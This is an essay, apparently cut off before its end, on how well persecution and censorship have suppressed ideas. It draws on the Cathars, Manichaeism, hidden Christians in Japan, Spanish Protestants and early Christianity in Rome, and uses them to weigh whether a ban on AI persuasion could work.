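# How well states can block the spread of ideas, and what that implies for banning AI persuasion

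## What counts as blocking an idea?

Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) want to ban AI systems from optimizing human belief, which means choosing words or actions in order to change what people think. Whether such a ban could work depends partly on whether states can control belief at all. The main evidence is historical, because governments and churches have for centuries killed believers, burned books, outlawed methods of persuasion and, more recently, blocked websites.

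In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (2026), David Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto, imagined Earth as a protected "slow zone" for humans. He said the bans such a place would need include a limit on how hard AIs may optimize culture. He was mostly pointing out how much people would have to give up to live there. Whether or not such a limit is desirable, one can study what happened to beliefs when states tried to stop them from spreading.

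The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for a piece of culture that passes from person to person by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a religious doctrine. People change what they copy, and they copy some versions more than others, so culture evolves in a loose sense. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2026), in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, gives the example of Black Forest cake. Versions that taste good or use local ingredients spread more, and no recipe runs to millions of words, because nobody could pass it on. Scholars disagree about whether culture comes in gene-like units, but to study suppression we need only the weaker premise that an idea lasts while people hold it or records preserve it, and grows when new people take it up.

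### Four targets and four outcomes

Suppression here means deliberate action by a state or church to stop an idea from spreading or surviving. A government can target the idea itself by making it a crime to profess or teach it in any form. It can imprison, exile or kill the idea's carriers, the people who hold it and can pass it on. It can close the channels that spread the idea, such as pulpits, presses, broadcasters and websites. Or it can impose a means restriction, which forbids a way of persuading people, whatever idea it is used to promote.

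A law against subliminal advertising is a means restriction, since it applies equally to commercial and political messages. The *Pro Human AI Declaration*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, contains another, a principle that AI may not exploit data about users' mental or emotional states. A general ban on using AI to optimize belief would also be a means restriction, at least as written. Medieval heresy trials are therefore only indirect evidence about such a ban, because they show how hard it is to remove a particular belief from a population, and a means restriction can succeed without removing any belief.

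Real campaigns tend to attack more than one target at once. When police raid a secret press, burn the pamphlets and jail the printer, they attack both a channel and a carrier, and historians may never learn which loss mattered more.

The possible outcomes of suppression also need to be defined carefully. Extinction means that no carriers remain. Containment means that the idea survives but stays within a small group or region. Delay means that the idea spreads about as far as it would have without suppression, but later. A censor can count a long delay as a victory if the idea was a call to revolt and the moment for revolt has passed. Backfire means that suppression leaves the idea more widespread or more strongly held than it would otherwise have been.

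Whether an idea looks contained or only delayed can depend on when someone looks. Feynman diagrams, the drawings that physicists have used since the late 1940s to organize calculations about particles, are a well-documented case. The Cold War ended informal contact between American and Soviet physicists months before Richard Feynman and Freeman Dyson introduced the diagrams. In Moscow, the influential physicist Lev Landau then blocked any discussion of them in his seminar. This was isolation and professional distaste more than a campaign of suppression, but it slowed the spread of the diagrams as a censor would want. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) went through each country's main physics journal page by page and counted the authors who used the diagrams. Soviet adoption began later than American adoption and stayed slow until 1955, when the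 "Atoms for Peace" initiatives allowed long visits between the two sides. After that, Soviet physicists took up the diagrams at a rate comparable to that in the United States and Japan. An observer in 1954 would have reported containment, but by 1959 it was plain that the diagrams had only been delayed.

### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists describe a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case produces. For ideas it is the average number of new carriers that each carrier produces, and one can build it from three quantities:

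reproduction number = contacts per year × chance of conversion per contact × years active

An idea grows when each carrier produces more than one new carrier on average, and declines when each produces fewer than one. The numbers in this table are invented to show how persecution changes the calculation.

| Situation | Contacts per year | Chance of conversion | Years active | Reproduction number |
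|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 10 | 0.05 | 4 | 2 |
| Arrests halve the active years | 10 | 0.05 | 2 | 1 |
| Arrests, and secrecy cuts contacts | 6 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Arrests, and martyrdom makes the idea more convincing | 10 | 0.12 | 2 | 2.4 |

Left alone, 100 carriers produce 200 successors, who produce 400. Arrests alone hold the sect at 100. If the survivors also go into hiding and meet fewer strangers, 100 carriers shrink to about eight after five generations. But if the public comes to admire the prisoners, and each conversation persuades 12 percent of listeners instead of 5, the sect grows faster than it did before the arrests. The last two rows show the same policy with different reactions from believers and bystanders, and those reactions are often what a government knows least about.

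Secrecy and martyrdom can also occur together. With six contacts a year, two active years and a conversion chance of 0.12 per contact, each member makes an average of 1.44 converts, so the sect still grows, though more slowly than it would have in peace. It would stop growing if the conversion chance fell to about 0.083. Evidence from Saudi Arabia suggests that one crackdown can both suppress and provoke opposition. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) cites earlier research which found that online activists who had been imprisoned there criticized the government less after their release, while their followers became more hostile to it.

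The four targets correspond roughly to the terms of the formula. Prison and execution shorten the active years. Closing a channel reduces contacts. A means restriction lowers the chance of conversion, and it may also reduce contacts if the forbidden method could reach millions. A ban on the idea itself works through whichever of these measures the police can enforce, and through any caution it inspires in everyone else.

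Bettencourt and colleagues fitted models of this family to the Feynman diagram data and produced what they believed were the first estimates of reproduction numbers for an idea. Their best-fitting model gave averages of about 15 for the United States, 25 for the Soviet Union and 65 for Japan. These are much higher than the numbers for most diseases because a physicist who learned the method could teach it for decades, not because physicists were in unusually frequent contact. Arrests that halved every carrier's active years would hardly matter, since half of 15 is still far above one.

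I would be wrong to lean on the exact values, though.

 

Their simplest model put the American reproduction number near 7, and another put it near 23, from the same data. Six years of records were also about equally consistent with the users of the diagrams winning in the end and with the sceptics winning. Reproduction numbers for ideas are useful for reasoning about what a policy changes, but they are poor forecasts.

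The formula also assumes that everyone a carrier meets is open to persuasion. If only half of them are, a reproduction number of 2 falls to 1 and growth stops. An idea with a reproduction number of 10 stops growing only when nine people in ten are closed to it. Bettencourt and colleagues point out that recruiting people to a rival idea has the same mathematical effect as vaccinating them. A state can therefore slow an idea without forbidding anything, by reaching people early with its own doctrine. Youth matters, as it did with Feynman diagrams. Over 80 percent of their early users in each country were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and older physicists mostly did not retrain.

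### Where ideas differ from diseases

The largest omission is ideas that people adopt only after several of their contacts have, whereas one infected person is enough to give someone measles. *Complex Contagions* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2017) reviews a decade of research on beliefs and behaviours that spread this way. Anything costly, difficult or unfamiliar is likely to do so, because people want to see that others find it credible and legitimate, or because, like a fax machine, it is of little use until others have it.

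*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) models this with two probabilities, a base chance of adoption per contact and a different chance once the number of adopting contacts reaches a threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the first two believers a person meets has a 1 percent chance of converting that person, and each later one has a 20 percent chance. Someone who knows four believers then has about a 37 percent chance of converting, while someone who knows two has about a 2 percent chance. Halving the number of believers a person knows therefore cuts the chance of conversion by far more than half, an effect the simple formula leaves out. The second probability can also be lower than the first, as with a rumour that loses its appeal once everybody has heard it.

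Persecution makes a belief riskier to hold, so it probably raises the number of believing friends a newcomer needs, and scattering a congregation may then stop its growth even if most members stay free. But a community in which everyone knows everyone gives people the repeated encouragement they need to adopt a risky belief. Guilbeault and colleagues describe a field experiment in 200 villages in Malawi, where researchers trained selected farmers in pit planting, a technique that can raise maize yields. Where village leaders chose whom to train, the technique had not spread at all in 45 percent of villages after three years. Choosing the farmers with a model of complex contagion made uptake more likely. Nobody suppressed pit planting, so an idea's failure to spread is weak evidence that somebody blocked it. According to *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025), researchers often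 cannot predict the path of a complex contagion from its starting conditions and have to watch it unfold.

Ideas also differ from viruses in that they can survive in writing. A virus without hosts is gone, but an idea can sit in an archive for centuries with no living carriers. How much that protects it depends on the idea. Bettencourt and colleagues knew of only one case in the three countries in which physicists had learned the diagrams well enough from print alone. Practically everyone else had dealt repeatedly with people who already used them. Keeping the teachers away therefore did much more to block a skill like that than burning the textbooks would have. A slogan or a short creed needs no apprenticeship, so a single surviving copy may be enough to revive it.

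### Why success is hard to measure

Eric Nelson, an editor of conservative books at HarperCollins, called it "delusional" to believe that limiting discussion of ideas makes them disappear, and said this belief had been proven wrong over and over. A 2021 post on the economics site Econlib quoted him with approval. One reader replied that the evidence has a selection problem, because an act of censorship that people have heard of probably failed, while successful ones go uncounted. The reader recalled a history professor saying that some heresies survive only in the records of the Catholic Church, which suppressed them.

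This is survivorship bias, and it can reverse a conclusion. If 70 of 100 bans worked, but later generations remember only 5 of those successes and 20 of the 30 failures, four out of five remembered bans will be failures, even though most bans worked.

Another reader objected that nobody can test a theory if all the evidence for it is invisible, and that the Church's successes are visible, since a professor was lecturing about them. This is a fair objection to the strong version of the claim. To address it, researchers can use the files of censors and inquisitors to list everything an authority tried to suppress, then trace each item forward, instead of starting with the ideas that became famous. These lists have gaps and describe the victims in the persecutors' words, but they include both successful and failed attempts at suppression.

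Even a complete list would not show what would have happened without the ban, since beliefs disappear for many reasons. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, Nongqawuse, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. By Kulveit's account they killed some 400,000 cattle, about 40,000 people starved, and the belief disappeared. If the colonial government had outlawed the prophecy in early 1857, the ban would now appear to have worked. A ban can also be wrongly judged to have backfired, because a movement that doubled under persecution might have tripled without it.

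People may also hide what they really think. In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a view one does not privately hold, to avoid the consequences of expressing one's real view. Under a harsh enough law, a country full of secret dissenters looks much like one full of sincere loyalists. Each dissenter sees only what others say and do in public and may conclude that nobody else agrees, so the silence can last for years and then end abruptly once a few people speak up.

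Researchers can sometimes use a list experiment to estimate how many people hold a belief they won't admit to. They give half of their respondents a list of harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list plus one dangerous statement. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.3, about 20 percent of people agree with the dangerous statement, and no individual has had to admit it. No one can survey people from the sixteenth century this way, and for most historical cases we can only guess what people privately believed. Hiding a belief can also eventually make it die out, because parents who hide it from the neighbours may hide it from their children as well.

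The standard quantitative way to estimate what would have happened without a ban is a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose printers in a northern province issue 100 religious pamphlets a year and printers in a neighbouring southern province issue 80. The north bans the pamphlets, and two years later the north issues 60 and the south 70. If we looked only at the north, the ban would seem to have removed 40 pamphlets a year. But the south lost 10 without a ban, perhaps because paper became more expensive or readers lost interest, and the north would presumably have lost about 10 as well. Subtracting those 10 from the 40 gives an estimated effect of 30 fewer pamphlets a year.

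This estimate assumes that the two provinces would have followed the same trend without the ban, and researchers usually check whether they did so in the years before it. But governments do not choose their targets at random. If the north banned pamphlets because they were about to spread rapidly there, the true effect was larger than 30. If northern printers moved their presses across the border, this raised southern output, and part of the apparent effect is relocation. The figure also covers only pamphlets, and northerners who stopped buying them may have continued to believe their claims.

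## When has persecution destroyed a religious movement?

Persecution has occasionally wiped out a religious movement, and more often reduced one to a remnant. The Cathars disappeared from southern France a little over a century after the pope sent a crusade against them. Manichaeism, which once had followers from North Africa to China, died out after successive empires outlawed it. Japan's rulers cut a Christian population of perhaps 300,000 to tens of thousands in hiding. Spain's Inquisition eliminated native Protestantism while the movement had only a few hundred followers.

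### The Cathars of Languedoc

Catholic writers of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries described the Cathars as dualists, who believed that an evil power had made the material world. Their ministers, whom historians call perfects, gave up sex, meat and property. Believers called them good men and good women. A believer became a perfect through the consolamentum, a laying-on of hands that only a perfect could perform. Most believers waited until they were dying to receive it. By rough modern estimates, Languedoc, the region around Toulouse and Carcassonne, had about a thousand perfects in the early thirteenth century, but nobody knows how many believers there were.

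Pope Innocent III called a crusade against the Cathars in 1208, after a knight of the Count of Toulouse murdered a papal legate. When the crusaders sacked Béziers in July 1209, the legates reported 20,000 dead, which historians consider inflated. Most of the victims were Catholics. At Minerve the next year, the crusaders burned 140 perfects (Cathar clergy) who refused to recant. The war lasted until 1229, when Count Raymond VII gave up much of his land and promised to hunt heretics in the rest. The perfects still had followers, but they were losing the nobles who had sheltered them.

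In 1233 Pope Gregory IX gave the work of inquisition to Dominican friars. *Endogenous dynamics of denunciation* (Estévez, Salihović and Sgourev 2024) reports that a medieval inquisitor usually began by interviewing local clergy and willing laypeople. He then announced a period of grace, during which people who told the truth about themselves and others could expect leniency. When it ended, he issued summonses, recalled witnesses he doubted, and could jail or torture them. A confession was complete only if it named other heretics.

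Notaries wrote the answers into registers that later inquisitors could consult. An inquisitor could compare a villager's story with the neighbours' stories, or with what the same villager had sworn ten years earlier. Between May 1245 and August 1246, two Dominicans questioned more than 5,500 people from the countryside near Toulouse, some of whom described meetings as far back as the 1180s.

Only people who refused to recant or who relapsed were burned. Most of those convicted received penances, and *The Medieval Inquisition* (Ormerod and Roach 2003) traces how these shifted from pilgrimage toward prison. Of 224 people sentenced at Gourdon in 1241–42, 68.7 percent had to go on pilgrimage, some as far as Canterbury or Constantinople, and 34.3 percent had to wear yellow crosses on their clothes. Church observers soon worried that pilgrims would spread heresy as they travelled. None of the Gourdon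 group went to prison, but in 1246 inquisitors imprisoned 23 of 207 suspects, and by the early fourteenth century the share imprisoned in Toulouse was over 60 percent.

The crosses also isolated their wearers. If someone wearing them met a known heretic, inquisitors treated their repentance as false, and the penalty could be prison or burning at the stake. Neighbours who stood near a cross-wearer risked suspicion, so gathering an audience for a sermon became very hard. By 1246 the authorities had to forbid people to mock cross-wearers or refuse them business.

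Penances could also create sympathy for heretics. *The Heretical Dissidence of the 'Good Men' in the Albigeois (1276–1329)* (Théry, 2016) analyses a confession from 1286 in which Raimon de Baffignac of Castres recalled complaining to a knight about the payments and pilgrimages the clergy imposed. The knight replied that he knew people who could offer better terms. A year later, the knight took Raimon to a hideout on a riverbank to eat fish with two good men.

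By then few of the good men, or perfects, were left to meet. The fortress of Montségur fell in March 1244, and its captors burned about 210 people, including much of the movement's leadership. In 1250 the inquisitor Rainier Sacconi, himself a former Cathar, estimated that about 200 perfects remained in the churches of Languedoc and fewer than 4,000 worldwide. A revival around 1300, led by only ten perfects, alarmed the Church, but inquisitors hunted them down within about a decade. Guillaume Bélibaste, the last known perfect in Languedoc, escaped to the Kingdom of Valencia, but a paid informer posing as a believer lured him back across the mountains, and he was burned in 1321.

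Small groups lasted some decades longer in Italy. After that, little remained except a few Cathar books and the persecutors' files. Only a perfect could make another perfect, so even a believer who owned a copy of the ritual could not restart the line of perfects.

### Did targeting the well connected work?

The economist Ormerod and the historian Roach think the inquisitors won because they learned whom to arrest. They change one assumption of the spreading model, that every carrier has the same number of contacts. They propose instead that heresy spread on something close to a scale-free network, in which most people know few others and a handful know a great many.

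A made-up example shows why this would matter. Suppose that 990 villagers have 4 contacts each, 10 travelling preachers have 200 each, and an idea has a 5 percent chance of passing along any one contact. About a third of all contacts lead to a preacher, because preachers have so many. Someone who has just caught the idea from a contact therefore has about 69 other contacts on average, and passes it to 3.4 of them. The authorities would have to arrest about seven in ten people at random to push that number below one. If they arrested the ten preachers instead, nobody left would have more than three other contacts, and the number would fall to 0.15 or less.

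On this account, the slaughter at Béziers failed because it was close to random, and the later Inquisition succeeded because it went after the preachers and the people who moved them around. Ormerod and Roach point to the manual that the inquisitor Bernard Gui finished in the 1320s, which recommends asking suspected Cathars who had brought heretics to a house, who had visited them there and who had escorted them away. In 1293 inquisitors in Pavia sent a spy, and then a party of Franciscans, to seize one Milanese heretic in what is now Slovenia. The operation cost £25,000 to £30,000 in modern money.

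The evidence shows that inquisitors cared about key people, but it does not show that heresy had a scale-free network or that targeting these people destroyed it. Ormerod and Roach acknowledge that their evidence is far more qualitative than quantitative, and they did not measure how many contacts anyone had. Gui's questions are also ones any detective would ask. The mass interrogations of 1245–46 look more like a broad sweep than a targeted search, although a broad sweep may have been the way to find the preachers. In the register that contains the Gourdon sentences, punishments rose with the seriousness of the offences, especially taking part in heretical rituals, but a convict's ties to other convicts made no detectable difference.

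Estévez and colleagues argue that denunciations also exaggerate how central the leaders were. They reconstructed a 1335 trial in Giaveno, in north-western Italy, of Waldensians, a movement of lay preachers whom the Church had also declared heretical. The first people summoned denied everything. Then the inquisitor tortured Iohannes Gauterii, who gave 65 names, more than a quarter of all those the trial produced. The inquisitor tortured three more people, and soon nearly everyone was talking. But the witnesses increasingly repeated names he already had. The man they denounced most often, 44 times, had already fled the village, so blaming him was safe. A network drawn from these denunciations would look more centralized than the movement really was.

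The same trial is evidence against Ormerod and Roach's claim that France and Italy saw no further outbreak of organised dissent until the Reformation. Waldensians were still meeting in the Alpine valleys in 1335, and their descendants joined the Protestants two centuries later. Estévez and colleagues suggest that inquisitors investigated one part of a network until they heard only familiar names and then moved on, which broke local groups but left the wider movement alive. The Inquisition had advantages in Languedoc that it lacked in the Alps, including a conquered nobility and a French crown willing to enforce its sentences. Targeting probably helped, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the conquest.

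### Was there a Cathar church to destroy?

Some historians doubt that the Church was fighting an organised rival. R. I. Moore argues in *The War on Heresy* (2012) that the Cathars were largely a myth, and that secular and religious elites used the fear of heresy to extend their own authority. In his account, many of the accused were admired local holy people or critics of the clergy. Théry also sees support for the good men as a protest against clerical power, and thinks that some dissidents took up dualism only from about the 1220s, partly in response to the Church's intransigence and persecution. The sceptics in the essay collection *Cathars in Question* (reviewed in Medievally Speaking, 2017) hold that the heretics of Languedoc began to organise only when crusaders and inquisitors attacked them.

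In his review of *The War on Heresy* for Reviews in History, the historian Peter Biller argues that this picture depends on leaving out evidence. Moore relied on a study by Mark Pegg that used only one inquisition manuscript. Other records describe a Cathar council, bishops, ordinations and a letter from a Cathar bishop in Italy to one in Languedoc. Pegg and Moore also interpret the believers' ritual bow to the perfects as everyday courtesy. Biller points out that witnesses in the manuscript Pegg used often said a heretic had taught them exactly how to perform the bow, which would be odd if it were ordinary good manners.

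Biller's case is strong for the 1230s and later, when the records are fullest, and the two sides disagree less about that period than their rhetoric suggests. *Medievally Speaking* quotes Moore as finding surprising agreement on the facts that can be established, and David d'Avray, in *The Cathars from Non-Catholic Sources* (2016), notes that Moore himself accepts that dualist heresy flourished in the thirteenth century. The disagreement matters most for the "before" figure of a thousand perfects. If the sceptics are right about the years around 1200, that count projects a later organisation backwards, and persecution partly created the church it later destroyed. Neither side disputes that the good men had disappeared by the 1320s.

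### Manichaeism

The prophet Mani founded Manichaeism in third-century Mesopotamia, then part of the Persian Empire. He taught that light and darkness were at war in the world, and he presented himself as the successor of Zoroaster, the Buddha and Jesus. His church had two ranks, an ascetic elect and the hearers who fed and housed them. In the 270s the Persian king Bahram I imprisoned Mani, who died in chains, and the king's officials persecuted his followers. Many fled, taking the religion east along the trade routes and west into the Roman Empire.

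In 302 the emperor Diocletian ordered that Manichaean leaders be burned together with their books. He also ordered that ordinary followers be executed, and that followers of high rank lose their property and be sent to the mines. His Christian successors continued the persecution. Theodosius I took away the Manichaeans' right to leave property by will in 381, and a law of 527 made the faith punishable by death. Augustine of Hippo, who had been a lay follower for about nine years, became the faith's most effective critic in Latin. The western communities had largely disappeared by the end of the sixth century.

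In Mesopotamia the Manichaeans lasted longer, until the caliph al-Mahdi set up an office to hunt them in the late eighth century. Nobody has a reliable total for the religion at any date, but Ibn al-Nadim, a Baghdad bookseller, wrote in the 980s that he had known about 300 Manichaeans in the city a few decades earlier and that fewer than five remained. Some had moved to Samarkand in Central Asia. He wrote that when the governor there planned to kill them, a foreign king who shared their faith threatened to kill the Muslims in his own lands, and the governor backed down.

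Manichaeism's strongest protector was the Uighur Empire on the Mongolian steppe, whose ruler had converted in the 760s. Tang China tolerated Manichaean temples largely to please the Uighurs. Their empire collapsed in 840, and by 843 the Tang court was closing the temples, burning scriptures and executing clergy. Surviving Manichaeans on the south-eastern coast blended their practices with Buddhism and Daoism. The Ming dynasty outlawed the religion again in the late fourteenth century, and it faded out over the following centuries. A stone statue of Mani still stands in a temple near Quanzhou, where local worshippers came to treat him as a Buddha.

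Manichaeism took more than a thousand years to die out because, until late in its history, its followers could usually find refuge beyond their persecutors' reach. No single empire destroyed it. It died out after those refuges disappeared, and outside Central Asia it rarely had a Manichaean ruler to provide one. For centuries scholars knew the religion mainly from its enemies' writings. In the twentieth century archaeologists and dealers recovered Manichaean books from Egypt and the deserts of western China, so the doctrine survives, although no one practises it in an unbroken tradition.

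### Christianity in Japan

The Jesuit Francis Xavier brought Christianity to Japan in 1549. By 1614 it had around 300,000 followers, or about one person in fifty. That year the Tokugawa shogunate, Japan's military government, banned the religion nationwide, expelled the missionaries and began demolishing churches. Some priests hid or secretly returned, and officials executed those they caught, often with the people who had sheltered them. In 1622 they killed 55 Christians in one day at Nagasaki.

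The officials came to prefer apostates to martyrs. They hung prisoners upside down over a pit, sometimes for days, until the prisoners renounced the faith or died. Cristóvão Ferreira, the head of the Jesuit mission, renounced it under this torture in 1633 and then helped interrogate other Christians. When peasants rebelled in 1637 at Shimabara, a heavily Christian district, the government's army killed nearly all of them, about 37,000 people by the usual estimate. The shogunate had already forbidden Japanese people to travel abroad, and after the rebellion it expelled the Portuguese. When a Portuguese embassy came from Macau in 1640 to ask for trade, officials beheaded 61 of its members.

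Routine paperwork then replaced much of the violence. Every household had to register with a Buddhist temple, whose priest certified that its members were not Christians. Neighbouring households, usually in groups of five, answered for one another's conduct, and public notices offered silver to anyone who betrayed a priest. In Nagasaki and nearby areas, officials went from house to house each year and made residents step on an image of Christ or Mary. This led to preference falsification, as hidden Christians stepped on the image, then went home and recited a prayer of contrition.

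In terms of the spreading model, the state had cut contacts with outsiders almost to zero. The faith could pass only from parents to children, and the state still caught large groups of believers. A search near Nagasaki in 1657 and 1658 led to about 600 arrests and more than 400 executions. But the believers had an advantage over the Cathars, because Catholic doctrine allows a layperson to baptize when no priest is available. Villages appointed their own baptizers and calendar-keepers, and taught children prayers with Latin and Portuguese words that nobody understood any longer.

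In March 1865 a group of villagers from Urakami approached Bernard Petitjean, a French priest who had just opened a church for foreigners in Nagasaki. They told him that they shared his faith and asked to see the statue of Mary. Tens of thousands of other Christians then came to light, and a common estimate is 30,000. That is about a tenth of the number in 1614. Japan's population had roughly doubled since then, so the Christian share had fallen from one person in fifty to one in a thousand.

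The ban was still in force, and the authorities deported more than 3,000 people from Urakami. Over 600 of them died in exile before the government took down the notices against Christianity in 1873. Perhaps half of the hidden Christians never rejoined the Catholic Church. After seven generations without priests, their own rites had become the religion of their ancestors, and a few elderly people have kept them up into this century.

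### Protestants in Spain

Spain's Protestants had much less time to establish themselves. In 1557 and 1558 the Inquisition discovered two circles of well-connected clergy, nuns and laypeople, about 55 people in Valladolid and about 120 in Seville. One of the Seville group's couriers, Julián Hernández, had been smuggling Spanish New Testaments from Geneva. The inquisitors arrested almost everyone who had not fled and made the sentencing a public spectacle, with King Philip II attending one of the ceremonies at Valladolid in October 1559. Tribunals burned about a hundred people for Protestantism over the next few years, and after that most of the Protestants they tried were foreigners.

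The crown also tried to keep foreign ideas out of the country. It made importing unlicensed books a capital crime in 1558, alongside the Index of Forbidden Books, and the next year it barred Spaniards from most foreign universities. The ideas survived among exiles. Casiodoro de Reina, a monk who had escaped from Seville, published a complete Spanish Bible in Basel in 1569, and revised versions of it are still standard among Spanish-speaking Protestants. Inside Spain, no native Protestant movement reappeared until the nineteenth century.

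Protestantism might have stayed small in Spain anyway. But in France, similar cells grew into a mass movement within about a decade, so the arrests may well have stopped a movement that was about to spread. The Inquisition already had tribunals, informers and eighty years of practice when it found the two groups.

Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021) studied a separate question, how the Inquisition affected Spain in the long run. For *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, they collected records of 67,521 trials, about half of the 136,000 that they estimate the Inquisition held between 1478 and 1834. For each modern municipality, they calculated the share of years in which at least one local person was on trial, counting only years for which records survive. They then compared this "inquisitorial intensity" with present-day surveys, education levels and income, estimated from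 the brightness of lights at night.

Places with no recorded trials had a median income of €19,450 per person, while those where the Inquisition was active in more than three years out of four had less than €18,000. By the study's estimate, Spain's annual output would be 4.1 percent higher today if the Inquisition had never existed. Persecution in half of all years, compared with none, is associated with a drop of 2.7 percentage points in the share of people with higher education, which averages 47.5 percent. Trust in other people is slightly lower in heavily persecuted places, and church attendance is higher.

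Drelichman and colleagues argue that the Inquisition picked richer places rather than ones that were already poor, because it was funded by fines and confiscations and had reason to look for heretics among the rich. They used old hospitals as a sign of early sixteenth-century wealth, and found that persecution was five times as intense in the Castilian municipalities that had one. Controlling for hospitals reduced the estimated effect of persecution on income by a third and roughly halved the effect on church attendance.

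They concede that they cannot strictly prove causation. If rich towns attracted inquisitors and later declined because trade moved elsewhere, the data would look much the same. The figures also cover every kind of defendant, including converts from Judaism and Islam and blasphemers, so they don't isolate the harm done by keeping Protestantism out. They are better evidence of what centuries of secret denunciation may do to a society.

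### What the successful campaigns had in common

All of these campaigns needed persistence. The Cathars held out for 112 years after the sack of Béziers, and Japan still required temple certificates two and a half centuries after the ban. Spain is a partial exception. The Inquisition broke up the country's Protestant circles within about five years, but the tribunals stayed in place for more than 250 years to stop new ones from forming.

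The authorities also got ordinary people to do much of the watching. The Spanish Inquisition could instil fear across the country with only about 380 trials a year because the evidence came from relatives and acquaintances. Japan's system of neighbour groups and temple priests was more thorough, and cheap enough to run for generations.

Controlling borders mattered as much as using informers. Spain and Japan both restricted travel and foreign books, which was easier for Japan because it is surrounded by sea. The Cathars could flee to Italy or Aragon, and Manichaeans almost anywhere, which is a large part of why both movements lasted as long as they did.

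The persecutors always had another faith to offer, with its own clergy, festivals and funerals. A Cathar believer who stopped following the good men could still attend Mass, and a Japanese Christian who registered at a temple received a Buddhist burial. Most of the targets were also small minorities within the persecuting state, or had lost their powerful protectors before the persecution that destroyed them. Manichaeism was widespread, but it was usually a minority faith where it was persecuted.

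These conditions may not be sufficient. The cases were chosen because persecution largely succeeded, and some failed persecutions had several of the same features. The comparison between the Cathars and the Japanese Christians suggests that a movement's own rules also matter, because a faith that depends on a chain of ordained ministers is easier to destroy than one that any parent can pass on.

Persecution harmed many people besides the believers whom the authorities meant to stop. Crusaders killed Catholics at Béziers along with heretics, and many of the Shimabara rebels had risen against ruinous taxes as well as for their faith. In Japan, officials executed perhaps several thousand Christians apart from the rebels, and tortured many others into renouncing their religion. Others survived by betraying people they loved. The villagers at Giaveno began by naming people outside their families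 and congregation, but by the end of the five-week trial they had denounced fellow worshippers 537 times and their own relatives 80 times.

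## When has persecution failed?

Christianity outlasted the Roman emperors who tried to stop it, English Protestantism outlasted Mary I, and religion in Russia outlasted the Soviet Union. In most of these cases the evidence shows only that the persecutors failed, though believers often remember the persecution as having backfired by winning converts.

### Christians in the Roman Empire

For most of the first two centuries, Roman action against Christians was "local and sporadic". Scholars generally accept this description, by the historian G. E. M. de Ste. Croix, according to *The Maltreatment of Early Christians*. The first empire-wide campaign began in December 249, when the emperor Decius ordered everyone to sacrifice to the gods in public. *Christian Persecution in Antiquity* (Kinzig, 2021) suggests that Decius wanted to integrate Christians by force more than to kill them.

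Local commissions gave a certificate to each person who sacrificed, and many of these certificates survive on Egyptian papyrus. Only a minority of Christians seem to have refused or evaded the order to sacrifice. Some bribed officials for a certificate, and the bishop of Smyrna sacrificed in person. Bishop Dionysius of Alexandria recorded fewer than twenty executions in his city. Soldiers hunted for Dionysius but did not search his house, where he was. The campaign faded within about a year and ended when Decius died fighting the Goths in June 251.

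The emperor Valerian targeted the Church's leaders. In 257 he exiled clergy who rejected the Roman gods, and in 258 he ordered the execution of bishops, priests and deacons who held to their faith. Two years later the Persians captured him. His son Gallienus returned the churches' property, and Christians then had four decades of near-peace.

Rome's most severe persecution of Christians began under Diocletian in 303. Within about a year he issued four edicts, which ordered officials to demolish churches and burn scriptures, then to jail the clergy, and finally to make everyone sacrifice to the gods. But he shared power with three other rulers, and one of them, Constantius, did little in Gaul and Britain beyond pulling down churches. The persecution had largely stopped in the West by 306 but continued on and off in the East until 313.

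Even in the East, many officials preferred a show of compliance to making martyrs. In Palestine they dragged clergy to the altar, made them touch the sacrifice and let them go. They released others who were still shouting that they had not sacrificed. An Egyptian Christian named Copres, who had to sacrifice before a court would hear his lawsuit, sent a pagan friend to do it for him. In April 311 Galerius, who had pressed Diocletian to begin the persecution, legalized Christianity from his deathbed and asked Christians to pray for the empire.

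Kinzig cites estimates of 3,000 to 3,500 deaths in the persecution under Diocletian. If the empire had about six million Christians, a common guess, that is at most one in 1,700. In the spreading model, so few deaths would barely change the average number of years a carrier stays active. Apostasy was a much greater threat, but the churches learned to reverse it. In 251 a synod at Carthage agreed to readmit, after penance, Christians who had bought certificates of sacrifice without actually sacrificing. In 252, when another persecution seemed near, a council extended this to those who had sacrificed. Strict Christians objected, and some broke away. Medieval inquisitors prevented this kind of recovery by keeping records and burning people who relapsed.

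### Did the martyrs make Christianity grow?

Around 197 Tertullian, a Christian writer in Carthage, told Roman governors that Christians multiplied whenever they were cut down, because "the blood of Christians is seed". He wrote this half a century before the emperor Decius began the first empire-wide persecution, so he cannot have been describing the effect of one.

The sociologist Rodney Stark showed in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) that the religion could have grown as it did without any sudden mass conversions. He assumed 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and growth of 40 percent per decade:

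Christians in year *t* = 1,000 × 1.4^((*t* − 40)/10)

This gives about 7,500 Christians in the year 100, 218,000 in 200 and 6.3 million in 300, or roughly a tenth of the empire. Bart Ehrman explains in *The Rate of Christian Growth* that every ten Christians would have needed to add only four more in a decade, a growth rate of 40 percent. The Mormon church has grown at a similar pace. The required rate depends on the starting number. In *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, Ehrman starts with about 20 believers soon after Jesus's death, and their number has to grow by 56 percent per decade to reach six million by 312.

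Hopkins (1998), in *Christian Number and Its Implications*, adopts Stark's starting number and places the greatest pre-Constantine growth in the third century, when emperors were persecuting Christians across the empire. Any group that grows at a constant rate adds most of its numbers late, with or without persecution, so this timing alone doesn't support Tertullian. Hopkins also reports a guess by the church historian Adolf von Harnack that Christians rose from 7 to 10 percent of the population between 250 and 312. If the total population was steady, that is only about 6 percent growth per decade. Because the estimates differ so much, nobody can tell whether persecution sped up or slowed the growth.

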